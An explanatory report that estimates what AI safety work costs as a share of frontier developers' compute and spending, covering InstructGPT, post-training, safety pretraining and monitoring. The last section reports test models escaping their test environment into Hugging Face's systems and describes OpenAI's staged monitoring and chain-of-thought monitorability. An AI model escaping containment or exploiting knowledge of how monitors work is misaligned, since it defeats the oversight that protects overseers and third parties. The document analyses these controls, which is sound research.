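# What AI safety work costs in compute and staff, compared with frontier AI budgets

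## What counts as safety work, and as a share of what

AI safety work is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to prevent serious harm from them. It includes research, training, testing, monitoring and security. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay for it from the same budgets as their other work, and the two largest inputs are computing power ("compute") and staff. Few of them publish how much goes to safety. OpenAI once promised 20% of its compute, and Anthropic disclosed a figure of about 6% in 2026. Comparing the two figures requires knowing what each is a percentage of.

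A safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total. Sources differ on what counts as safety work. Some work is plainly about safety, such as testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Capabilities work makes models more able. A good deal of work is dual-purpose. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both easier to control and easier to sell, so its cost could be counted under either heading. The choice of total matters just as much, because the same spending can look generous as a share of a small total and negligible as a share of a large one.

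### How developers build and run a model

A language model's training starts with pretraining, a usually long stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent way of responding to users. Post-training is all the training that follows, for both ability and behaviour. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Developers also give models tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to pass a test, and reward success.

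Companies also run experiments around these stages, including trial runs on small models, comparisons of training methods, runs that fail, and tests of ideas that never reach a product. Research compute is all the computing power used to develop models, including both experiments and training. Once a model is on sale, the company also needs compute to run it for customers. Running a model is called inference. Inference happens during research too, because a model has to produce answers before anyone can rate them, but in company accounts the term usually means only running models for customers.

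Safety work happens at each of these stages. Before pretraining, developers can filter dangerous material, such as instructions for growing pathogens, out of the training text. During post-training, they teach the model to refuse some requests and to be honest about what it has done. Researchers also run safety experiments, such as trying to provoke misbehaviour and studying what happens inside the model as it computes an answer. After release, a second model can check the first one's inputs and outputs for signs of misuse. Security staff protect the finished model from theft, which costs more in salaries than in compute and also causes inconvenience.

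Monitoring overhead is the compute used to watch a model, as a percentage of the compute being watched. It is higher than the safety share of total compute because the compute being watched doesn't include the monitor itself. A monitor with an overhead of 10% uses 9.1% of the combined compute. The gap widens at higher percentages, and safety work equal to 25% of everything else is 20% of the total.

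Technical papers often give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Industry analysts more often count chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts every company's hardware into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is rated at 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would deliver about two petaflop/s-days in a day, but real training runs achieve less.

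### The totals a safety figure can be divided by

The smallest total in common use covers only the final training run that produced a particular released model. OpenAI's published ratio for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, uses this kind of total. It suits a technical paper because the researchers know exactly what the run consumed, but it leaves out all the earlier experiments.

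The cost of a final training run is hard for outsiders to estimate. For one OpenAI run, Epoch AI assumed a duration of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The highest cost those ranges allow is 3.7 times the lowest, and that leaves out uncertainty about how many chips were running.

Research compute is a wider total. Total compute also includes what is used to serve customers, and total spending also includes salaries, offices, marketing and other expenses. Staff shares are based on numbers of people instead. A careful count uses full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. A share of staff can't be converted into a share of compute, because a company could assign a tenth of its researchers to safety and let them use a fiftieth of its chips.

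Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, based on reporting by The Information, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Late in 2025 Anthropic was projecting a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. Training models cost $4.1 billion, which Epoch treats as research compute. A gross margin of 40% means that 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, was spent on delivering the service, and Epoch treats all of that as inference. Epoch lists the remaining $2.9 billion under staff, but this includes all other expenses because Epoch could not separate out salaries.

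Suppose that Anthropic had spent $250 million of that year's compute on safety. The sum is invented for the example.

| Total | What it includes | Anthropic in 2025 | $250 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | The run behind one released model | Not broken out | – |
| Research compute | Experiments and training | $4.1 billion | 6.1% |
| All compute | Research plus serving customers | $6.8 billion | 3.7% |
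| All spending | Compute, staff and everything else | $9.7 billion | 2.6% |
| All staff | People, or full-time equivalents | Not a sum of money | – |

A company that wanted to look committed could truthfully say 6%, and a critic could answer, just as truthfully, with less than 3%.

A percentage of one total can't be converted into a percentage of another at a fixed rate, because companies divide their money differently. Epoch's breakdown also covers MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Research compute was 42% of Anthropic's expenses, 45% of MiniMax's over the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's over the first half of that year. Z.ai spent only $9 million of its $312 million on inference. If each company gave 6.1% of its research compute to safety, safety would make up 2.6% of all spending at Anthropic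 and 3.6% at Z.ai. A developer with few customers will therefore appear to put more into safety when it is measured as a share of all spending, even if its research is no different.

"Research spending" can also be mistaken for research compute. OpenAI had about $19 billion of research and development expenses in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but only about $8 billion of that was compute. The same amount of safety spending would therefore be less than half as large a share of total research and development expenses as of compute spending.

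### Frontier budgets in late 2026

These totals are growing so fast that a safety figure means little without a date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

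The two end points are enough to reproduce Anthropic's growth rate of 4.2 times a year. Annualized third-quarter spending is about 91 times the 2023 level, and the midpoints of the two periods are a little over three years apart. Growth between them was uneven: Epoch AI cites press reports of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, so spending grew by a factor of nearly 6 in 2024 and 2.7 in 2025.

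The same documentation gives OpenAI's reported cloud bill as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, 2.4 times as much. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would be triple the year before. The electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses has grown at a similar rate, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

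Epoch converts those gigawatts to chips by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second method, which divides the cloud bill by rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024 (384,000 against 506,000), but they leave little doubt about the order of magnitude.

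A company's compute can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in money or in chips. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at the end of the year at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. That estimate comes from a rival, so it should be treated with caution. Epoch also suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less for its chips, many of which are custom designs from Amazon and Google. Promising a safety team a fifth of a company's chips is therefore different from promising it a fifth of the compute bill, particularly if the team gets the older hardware.

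Even "all compute" has no standard definition. Anthropic pays for the computing power that runs its Claude models on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and books the full revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay when Microsoft ran its models, and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch estimates that using one treatment rather than the other could change its estimates by 10% to 25%. Google DeepMind's total compute is even harder to determine, because it shares hardware with the rest of Google. Epoch's interval for DeepMind's part of Google's working AI chips runs from 32% to 67%, so even if an outsider knew exactly how much compute DeepMind used for safety, their estimate of safety's share of DeepMind's total would be uncertain by about a factor of two.

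At this pace of growth, a fixed dollar commitment quickly becomes a smaller share of compute spending. The $250 million in the example was 3.7% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. It would be 0.6% of annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026, and the company would have to spend about $1.45 billion to keep the share at 3.7%.

### What Anthropic's securities filing itemises

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the obvious place to look for a better figure, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its finances. The filing presents Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh the responsible development of AI alongside its stockholders' financial interests, but this statement of purpose does not include a budget.

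The first amendment, filed on November 2, added results for the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion in the second quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts compute and infrastructure at $9.863 billion, or 56% of that total. Neither account mentions a separate cost line for safety, though the full expense tables or their notes may contain one. Nobody has yet calculated a safety share from the filing's accounts, and the compute line would be a poor denominator because it combines research with serving customers.

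The amended figures also provide a check on the 2025 example, which Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative. Sacra, citing the filing, reports 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that Epoch used. Compute and infrastructure cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If the press figure of $6.8 billion for the full year is right, the last quarter cost about $2.4 billion. Sacra's ratios of revenue to compute imply roughly $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the second, so the 2025 total is consistent with a smooth rise in quarterly costs. But the split between research and inference rests on The Information's reporting alone.

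A company's total spending can change for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss to two such items, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and it took $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations. The donation charges alone made up 11% of the quarter's operating expenses. Both items lowered safety's share of total spending without any change in the safety work.

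The filing also discloses about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That figure isn't a useful total for calculating safety work's share, because it includes contracts that run as late as 2045. Of that amount, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that it plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. The complaint is about how Anthropic presents itself to investors and is not evidence of what the company spends.

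### The alignment tax

A safety share measures the resources that go into safety work, while the alignment tax is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make a model safer. The natural baseline for the tax is the model the same developer would have built if it had ignored safety. Nobody builds that model, so the tax is always partly an estimate.

The financial cost of safety work includes salaries, chips for safety experiments and the running cost of monitors. It also includes income the company turns away, which doesn't appear as an expense. According to Sacra's account of the filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Anthropic did collect that money, and only some of the breaches concern safety, but strict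 enforcement could cost the company several times the $250 million in the worked example.

Time needs to be counted separately from money because a developer can lose time without spending anything. A release may wait while testers finish, or a training run may stop while engineers look into a warning sign. How far a delay sets a developer back depends on how fast its competitors are moving. If a competitor's compute budget grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 12% in a month. A developer that began the month with the same budget and didn't increase it would end the month with the competitor spending about 12% more.

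Lost performance means the safer model does its job less well. It may refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, answer more slowly because a monitor has to read the reply first, or score lower on tests of skill. Customers notice these problems, but the problems show up in the company's accounts only as lost sales.

The tax can also be zero or negative. If training a model to be honest and to follow instructions makes it more useful, the developer gains from its safety spending, so it would report a positive safety share but bear no tax. A developer that spent nothing on safety research but shelved a finished model as too dangerous would bear a heavy tax despite reporting a safety share of zero.

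## What published training accounts show, from InstructGPT onwards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides one of the oldest and clearest public figures for the compute used in alignment training. It describes how OpenAI's alignment team turned GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which was trained to follow users' instructions. The paper reports the compute used for both GPT-3's pretraining and the added training, so readers can calculate the ratio.

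### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they spotted sensitive or harmful text. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The dataset was small, with 12,725 training prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers.

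The contractors also ranked answers that the models had produced, with between four and nine answers for each of 33,207 training prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt could yield up to 36 comparisons. A separate reward model learned from these comparisons to score any answer. The difference between two scores estimates the log-odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns), but its reward model had only 6 billion, because the smaller size saved compute and larger reward models had proved unstable in training.

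The reinforcement learning that followed used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. An algorithm called PPO adjusted the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, over 256,000 answers in all. In the full version, the algorithm maximised this quantity:

$$E\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E\left[\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(z)\right]$$

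Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π is the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. The β term penalizes the model in training (RL) more as it drifts further from the supervised model it started from (SFT). Without this penalty, the model tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The γ term rewards the model for giving a high probability to z, a passage of ordinary pretraining text. This term doesn't use human feedback, and OpenAI added it to recover performance lost in the rest of the training.

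### The compute, and what the figures omit

GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT models, supervised training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (0.13% of the pretraining compute) and reinforcement learning took 60 (1.65%), for a total of 1.8%.

The supervised model that used 4.9 petaflop/s-days was trained on 16 passes through the contractors' answers. The researchers started reinforcement learning from a different model, trained on two passes through the same answers with some pretraining data mixed in. Counting both runs is still reasonable because supervised models wrote most of the answers that the contractors ranked, and the choice barely changes the result.

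The published figures cover two training runs on the largest model. They leave out the reward model, the 1.3-billion and 6-billion-parameter versions of InstructGPT, and the trial runs used to choose settings, which included five learning rates for the largest supervised model alone. Because the figures are in petaflop/s-days, they also exclude contractors' pay and researchers' salaries. Ouyang and colleagues write that the whole project, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they give no total. Experiments can easily use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute.

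### Lost performance and its repair

Training on human feedback without the γ term lowered the largest model's scores below GPT-3's on several public tests of language skill. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Skill | GPT-3 | Human feedback only | Human feedback plus pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answering questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
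| DROP | Reasoning about figures in a passage | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| WMT 2015 | Translating French into English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

To reduce the performance losses, the researchers trained the model on eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data for every answer in the reinforcement learning. This recovered 78% of the loss on SQuADv2 and 69% in translation, but only 15% on DROP. It raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Increasing the penalty for drift worked less well. In the smallest model, some losses remained even with a penalty 100 times the usual size.

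Some of the loss on DROP may reflect the format of the model's answers rather than its ability. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the gap was much smaller, with the repaired model scoring 33.3 against GPT-3's 35.3. Without examples that show short answers, a model trained to write helpful replies will probably answer in full sentences, which lowers its score because DROP measures overlap with the expected words.

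The repair also seems to have used most of the compute. Eight examples for each of 256,000 answers makes about two million examples. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If every example filled the model's window of roughly 2,000 tokens, the repair took about 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. The human-feedback part of the run would then have needed only about 10, or 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining. This is an estimate from the published settings, since Ouyang and colleagues don't break down the 60. If it is right, most of the 1.65% is compute that OpenAI chose to use to avoid losing performance.

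### What the 1.8% paid for

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the cost of increasing alignment is "modest relative to pretraining". Their numbers support this if alignment means, as they define it, acting in accordance with the user's intentions. That definition counts learning to follow instructions entirely as alignment.

Alignment training also made the model worth paying for. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Most of the ranking and reinforcement-learning prompts came from customers. The researchers argued that alignment was a better investment than a larger model, at least for their customers' tasks. A company with no interest in safety could have spent the same money for that reason.

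The results more directly related to harm were mixed. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but without that instruction the difference disappeared. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. When a prompt asked for biased and offensive text, the largest InstructGPT model produced more toxic output than GPT-3, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 against 0.29.

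That pattern fits the contractors' instructions for labelling training data, which put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order only for the final evaluations. Just 0.4% of the prompts for the reward model contained an explicit safety constraint. Ouyang and colleagues did not train the model to refuse harmful requests, leaving that to later work. So the 1.8% includes a good deal of product development and excludes much of what developers now do for safety. The safety share of that figure can't be separated from the product share afterwards, because the same training steps taught the model to be useful and to be truthful.

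Even as a measure of the compute used for human feedback, the ratio applies to only one method on one model. By the six-operations rule, a larger model increases the compute for pretraining and human-feedback training in the same proportion, so the ratio depends mainly on how many tokens each stage uses. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days correspond to about 300 billion tokens. Later developers used far more. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI's original reinforcement-learning recipe would add only 0.09% to the compute for a run of that length. But developers have since changed the recipe, and post-training has grown much faster than pretraining.

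### Post-training after InstructGPT

When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. This changed when developers began training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and letting them write out their working at length.

Early reasoning models used little compute for reasoning training compared with pretraining. The essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* puts the total training cost of the first reasoning models at about 1.01 times that of their base models. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though it is only a best guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o. For R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Epoch puts reinforcement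 learning at one-fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. This training raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, which explains why developers wanted to do more of it.

Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. That pace can't last long, because if reasoning training starts at 10% of pretraining compute, one more tenfold increase brings the two level, and after that reasoning training can grow only as fast as the developer's whole budget. Epoch AI has also cautioned that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The upward trend in reasoning training is clearer than the amount of compute it now uses, because the leading American companies no longer publish training compute as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

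Companies that release their models' weights publish more. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on its own model, DeepSeek gives a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and says other open models are weak on hard tasks partly because too little was spent on their post-training. The amount this implies depends on what counts as pretraining. DeepSeek built V3.2 by training an earlier model on about 946 billion more tokens, and 10% of the cost of that continuation alone would be much less than 10% of the total including the earlier model's pretraining.

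The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, gives a full timetable for Olmo 3. Training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour per chip. Pretraining took 47 of those days and post-training nine, so post-training lasted 19% as long as pretraining. Days on a cluster are an imperfect measure of compute, because pretraining used only half the chips for its first nine and a half days. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, and the nine days include those repeated runs, unlike the figures for InstructGPT.

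The highest share comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the other 15% is the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi, Cursor used almost six times as much. The 85% is not all post-training, because it includes further pretraining on a large collection of code, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

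| Model | Added training | Measured against | What most of it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.8% | GPT-3's pretraining | Following instructions |
| o1 | Probably under 10% | GPT-4o's pretraining | Reasoning |
| R1-Zero | 20% | Base model's pretraining | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Pretraining cost | Reasoning and computer tasks |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 19% | Days spent on pretraining | Reasoning |
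| Composer 2.5 | 85% | All compute, including the base model | Coding |

There is some experimental evidence that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total compute budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They varied how much compute went to each stage to find the division at which the models solved the most puzzles on the first attempt. With a small budget, the best division put nearly all the compute into pretraining, because reinforcement learning could do little with a weak starting model. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. The percentages won't transfer to a commercial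 chatbot, because these models are tiny and chess puzzles have a single right answer, but the mechanism plausibly will. When Shen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, longer pretraining again made reinforcement learning more productive.

Most of these comparisons probably understate what post-training costs in money. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which chips do less efficiently than training on existing text. To convert operations into dollars, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's rated speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's one-fifth becomes two-fifths in dollars. Expanding post-training also requires a lot of testing and experimentation, which takes additional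 compute and time, as Epoch AI points out in a separate analysis of why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Why post-training no longer stands in for safety

In 2022, outsiders could use post-training compute as a rough estimate of alignment spending, although some of it went to product development. The same method would now give Composer 2.5 a safety share of nearly 85%, even though its developer describes the added training as a way to improve the model's speed, efficiency and coding.

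DeepSeek's report on V3.2 shows why the cost of safety training is hard to separate from the rest. The company first trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general computer tasks, coding tasks and search tasks. It used these models, along with material for writing and general questions, to produce training data for the final model. It then combined reasoning, computer tasks and "human alignment" in a single stage of reinforcement learning, because training on them one after another can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Automatic checks scored the reasoning and computer tasks, and a reward model scored the general ones using a set of criteria for each prompt. Safety training is somewhere in the general part of that stage and has no separate budget.

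Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) post-trained the models in *Alignment Pretraining* on data from Olmo 3's open recipe. Of the 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 (7%) were safety examples, such as harmful requests and attempts to trick the model. In a later stage, the models learned from 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, of which 26,000 (just under 10%) were about safety. If safety took the same proportion of Olmo 3's nine days of post-training, it would account for between 1% and 1.5% of the whole 56-day run. That estimate is probably too high, because the conversations come from the recipe for Olmo's ordinary chat model, while the nine days were spent on the reasoning model. The reasoning model also had to produce and learn from long chains of reasoning about mathematics and code.

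### The cost of training aimed at safety itself

Two projects from 2026 give clearer figures because they trained otherwise similar models with and without a safety measure. Both added the measure during pretraining, on the theory that a model learns expectations about how an AI behaves from its pretraining text and that later training only partly overrides them.

Tice and colleagues, half of them at the research group Geodesic, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They added synthetic documents to one model's training data, including news articles, textbook chapters and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then gave the models scenarios with two options and counted how often each chose the harmful one. The ordinary model chose it in 45% of cases and the model trained with the added documents in 9%. On scenarios from sources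 not used to create the documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Most of the benefit remained after post-training, when the rates were 34% and 9% with a prompt that also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well during a long task, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to such tasks.

Each model took about 20,000 H100-hours to pretrain, which costs $35,000 at $1.75 an hour, or $40,000 at the $2 that Ettinger and colleagues assume. A developer would have paid nearly all of this even without the added documents, which came to 5.5 billion tokens, or 1% of the training text. Training on them took about 200 H100-hours, or $400 at the higher price.

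Tice and colleagues used a mixture of other language models to write the documents, which also took compute. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, against six for training. If the largest open model they used, with 32 billion parameters, had written everything, writing the documents would have taken about one and a half times as many operations as training on them. Together, the writing and training would then equal about 2.5% of the run's compute. The writing takes less compute relative to the training as the trained model gets larger, because the model writing the documents can stay the same size.

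The safety-trained models also lost at most 4 percentage points on average across seven standard tests of ability. For a company competing on such tests, a 4-point loss could matter far more than $400.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They selected 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the collection, half harmful and half harmless by volume. They added a short first-person comment to each on what the passage meant in light of a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and totalled 2.7 billion, or 0.55% of the training mixture. The models followed the values more closely, resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and generally kept their other abilities.

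The 0.55% covers only the training on the comments. A separate model wrote each comment after reading the document up to where the comment went in. The selected documents contained about 55 billion tokens, so if the average insertion point was halfway through, that model read some 28 billion tokens to write fewer than 3 billion. It used about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so writing the comments would have taken roughly 2% as many operations as the main run, nearly four times as many as training on them. Writing and training together come to about 2.5%, close to the estimate for Tice and colleagues' method. This total excludes the compute the writing model used to read its guidelines and the time people spent checking samples of its work.

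Timing also affects how much compute is needed, and the two projects got different results from starting late. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already had. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, late comments were enough to protect against tricks, but they did little to improve the model's adherence to the written values and did not improve its choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. In those dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in their smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Adding the comments late also took more training compute, because the model had to go through the selected documents a second time, which could add as many as 58 billion tokens, or about 12% of the original run.

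If Minder and colleagues are right, a developer has to decide on the measure before pretraining starts. A developer that changed its mind later would have to retrain the model from scratch, adding the full cost of the run.

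## Measured costs of monitoring, testing and paused training

A developer pays once per model to add documents to the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did, but pays for monitoring as long as the model runs. OpenAI published an estimate of the cost of monitoring in August 2026, after its safeguards had failed that summer. In July, models that the company was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

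### How OpenAI monitors its models, and at what cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (published August 18, 2026) describes monitoring in stages. Small detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They use numbers the model has already calculated, so they need little extra compute. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute the further a case goes. The investigators examine the model's actions, any reasoning it has written down and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft.

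OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The system covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, provided the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all inference with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes it as covering all Astra inference, which is broader than OpenAI's wording. Before the change, OpenAI focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and left some runs with tools unmonitored.

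OpenAI estimates the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it says this varies substantially between workloads. The figure is unrelated to the company's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for safety research. Press accounts were unclear about what the 20% is a percentage of. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described an extra 20% compute burden on "aspects of training". The summary of Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts monitoring at "about 20% of compute overhead", which would literally mean a fifth of the overhead.

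In a reinforcement learning run, only generating answers counts as inference, so an overhead on inference raises the run's total compute by a smaller percentage. If generating answers took 70% of the compute, a 20% overhead on inference would add 14% to the total.

The company-wide overhead depends on how much compute the system monitors, which OpenAI has not disclosed, as The Next Web points out. If the system monitors 30% of the compute used for purposes other than monitoring, the overhead is 20% of 30%, or 6% of that compute. The table gives the overhead for other shares. The last column applies each percentage to the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026.

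| Share of other compute that is monitored | Overhead as a share of other compute | Overhead as a share of all compute | Cost in a $50 billion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.0% | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | 2% | 2.0% | $1.0 billion |
| 30% | 6% | 5.7% | $2.8 billion |
| 50% | 10% | 9.1% | $4.5 billion |

The 6% in the third row matches Anthropic's disclosed safety share only because the example uses 30%. The lower rows may be more accurate, because the system does not cover pretraining or, judging by what a spokesperson told The Register, serving customers. According to The Next Web, the spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. But even the lowest row comes to half a billion dollars a year.

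Token prices give a rough idea of whether 20% is a lot for a system that starts with such cheap detectors. Anthropic charges $25 per million tokens that Claude Opus 5 writes and $5 per million that it reads, according to MINT Research, which publishes a digest of AI news. At that ratio, having an equally expensive model read everything another model wrote once would cost 20% as much as the writing. OpenAI sends only part of the material to its costly investigators, so it probably either uses them often or has them check that material very thoroughly. Prices aren't the same as costs, though, and the monitored model also reads a lot during long tasks with tools.

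The 20% overhead also reflects OpenAI's decision about how many problems it is willing to miss, because monitors given more compute generally catch more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well one model could predict a second model's misbehaviour and other properties from what the second model wrote and did. Larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they had more compute to reason with. Accuracy rose faster with extra compute when the monitor could read the second model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

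The same research identified a use of compute that the 20% probably leaves out. Models that reason for longer are easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and has about the same ability. The smaller model would need more inference compute to keep up, and OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax". At equal compute, the tax is a slight loss of ability. OpenAI's summary doesn't include a percentage for the tax. The researchers trained each size of model only once, and they didn't count the extra time that users would have to wait.

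The 20% also excludes staff time. Keeping one person on shift around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees at 40 hours each. If each of the three teams OpenAI pages kept someone on shift, that would take about 13 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Having staff on call at home would cost less. Either way, the salaries are tiny compared with half a billion dollars of compute, but the company could otherwise assign these people to research.

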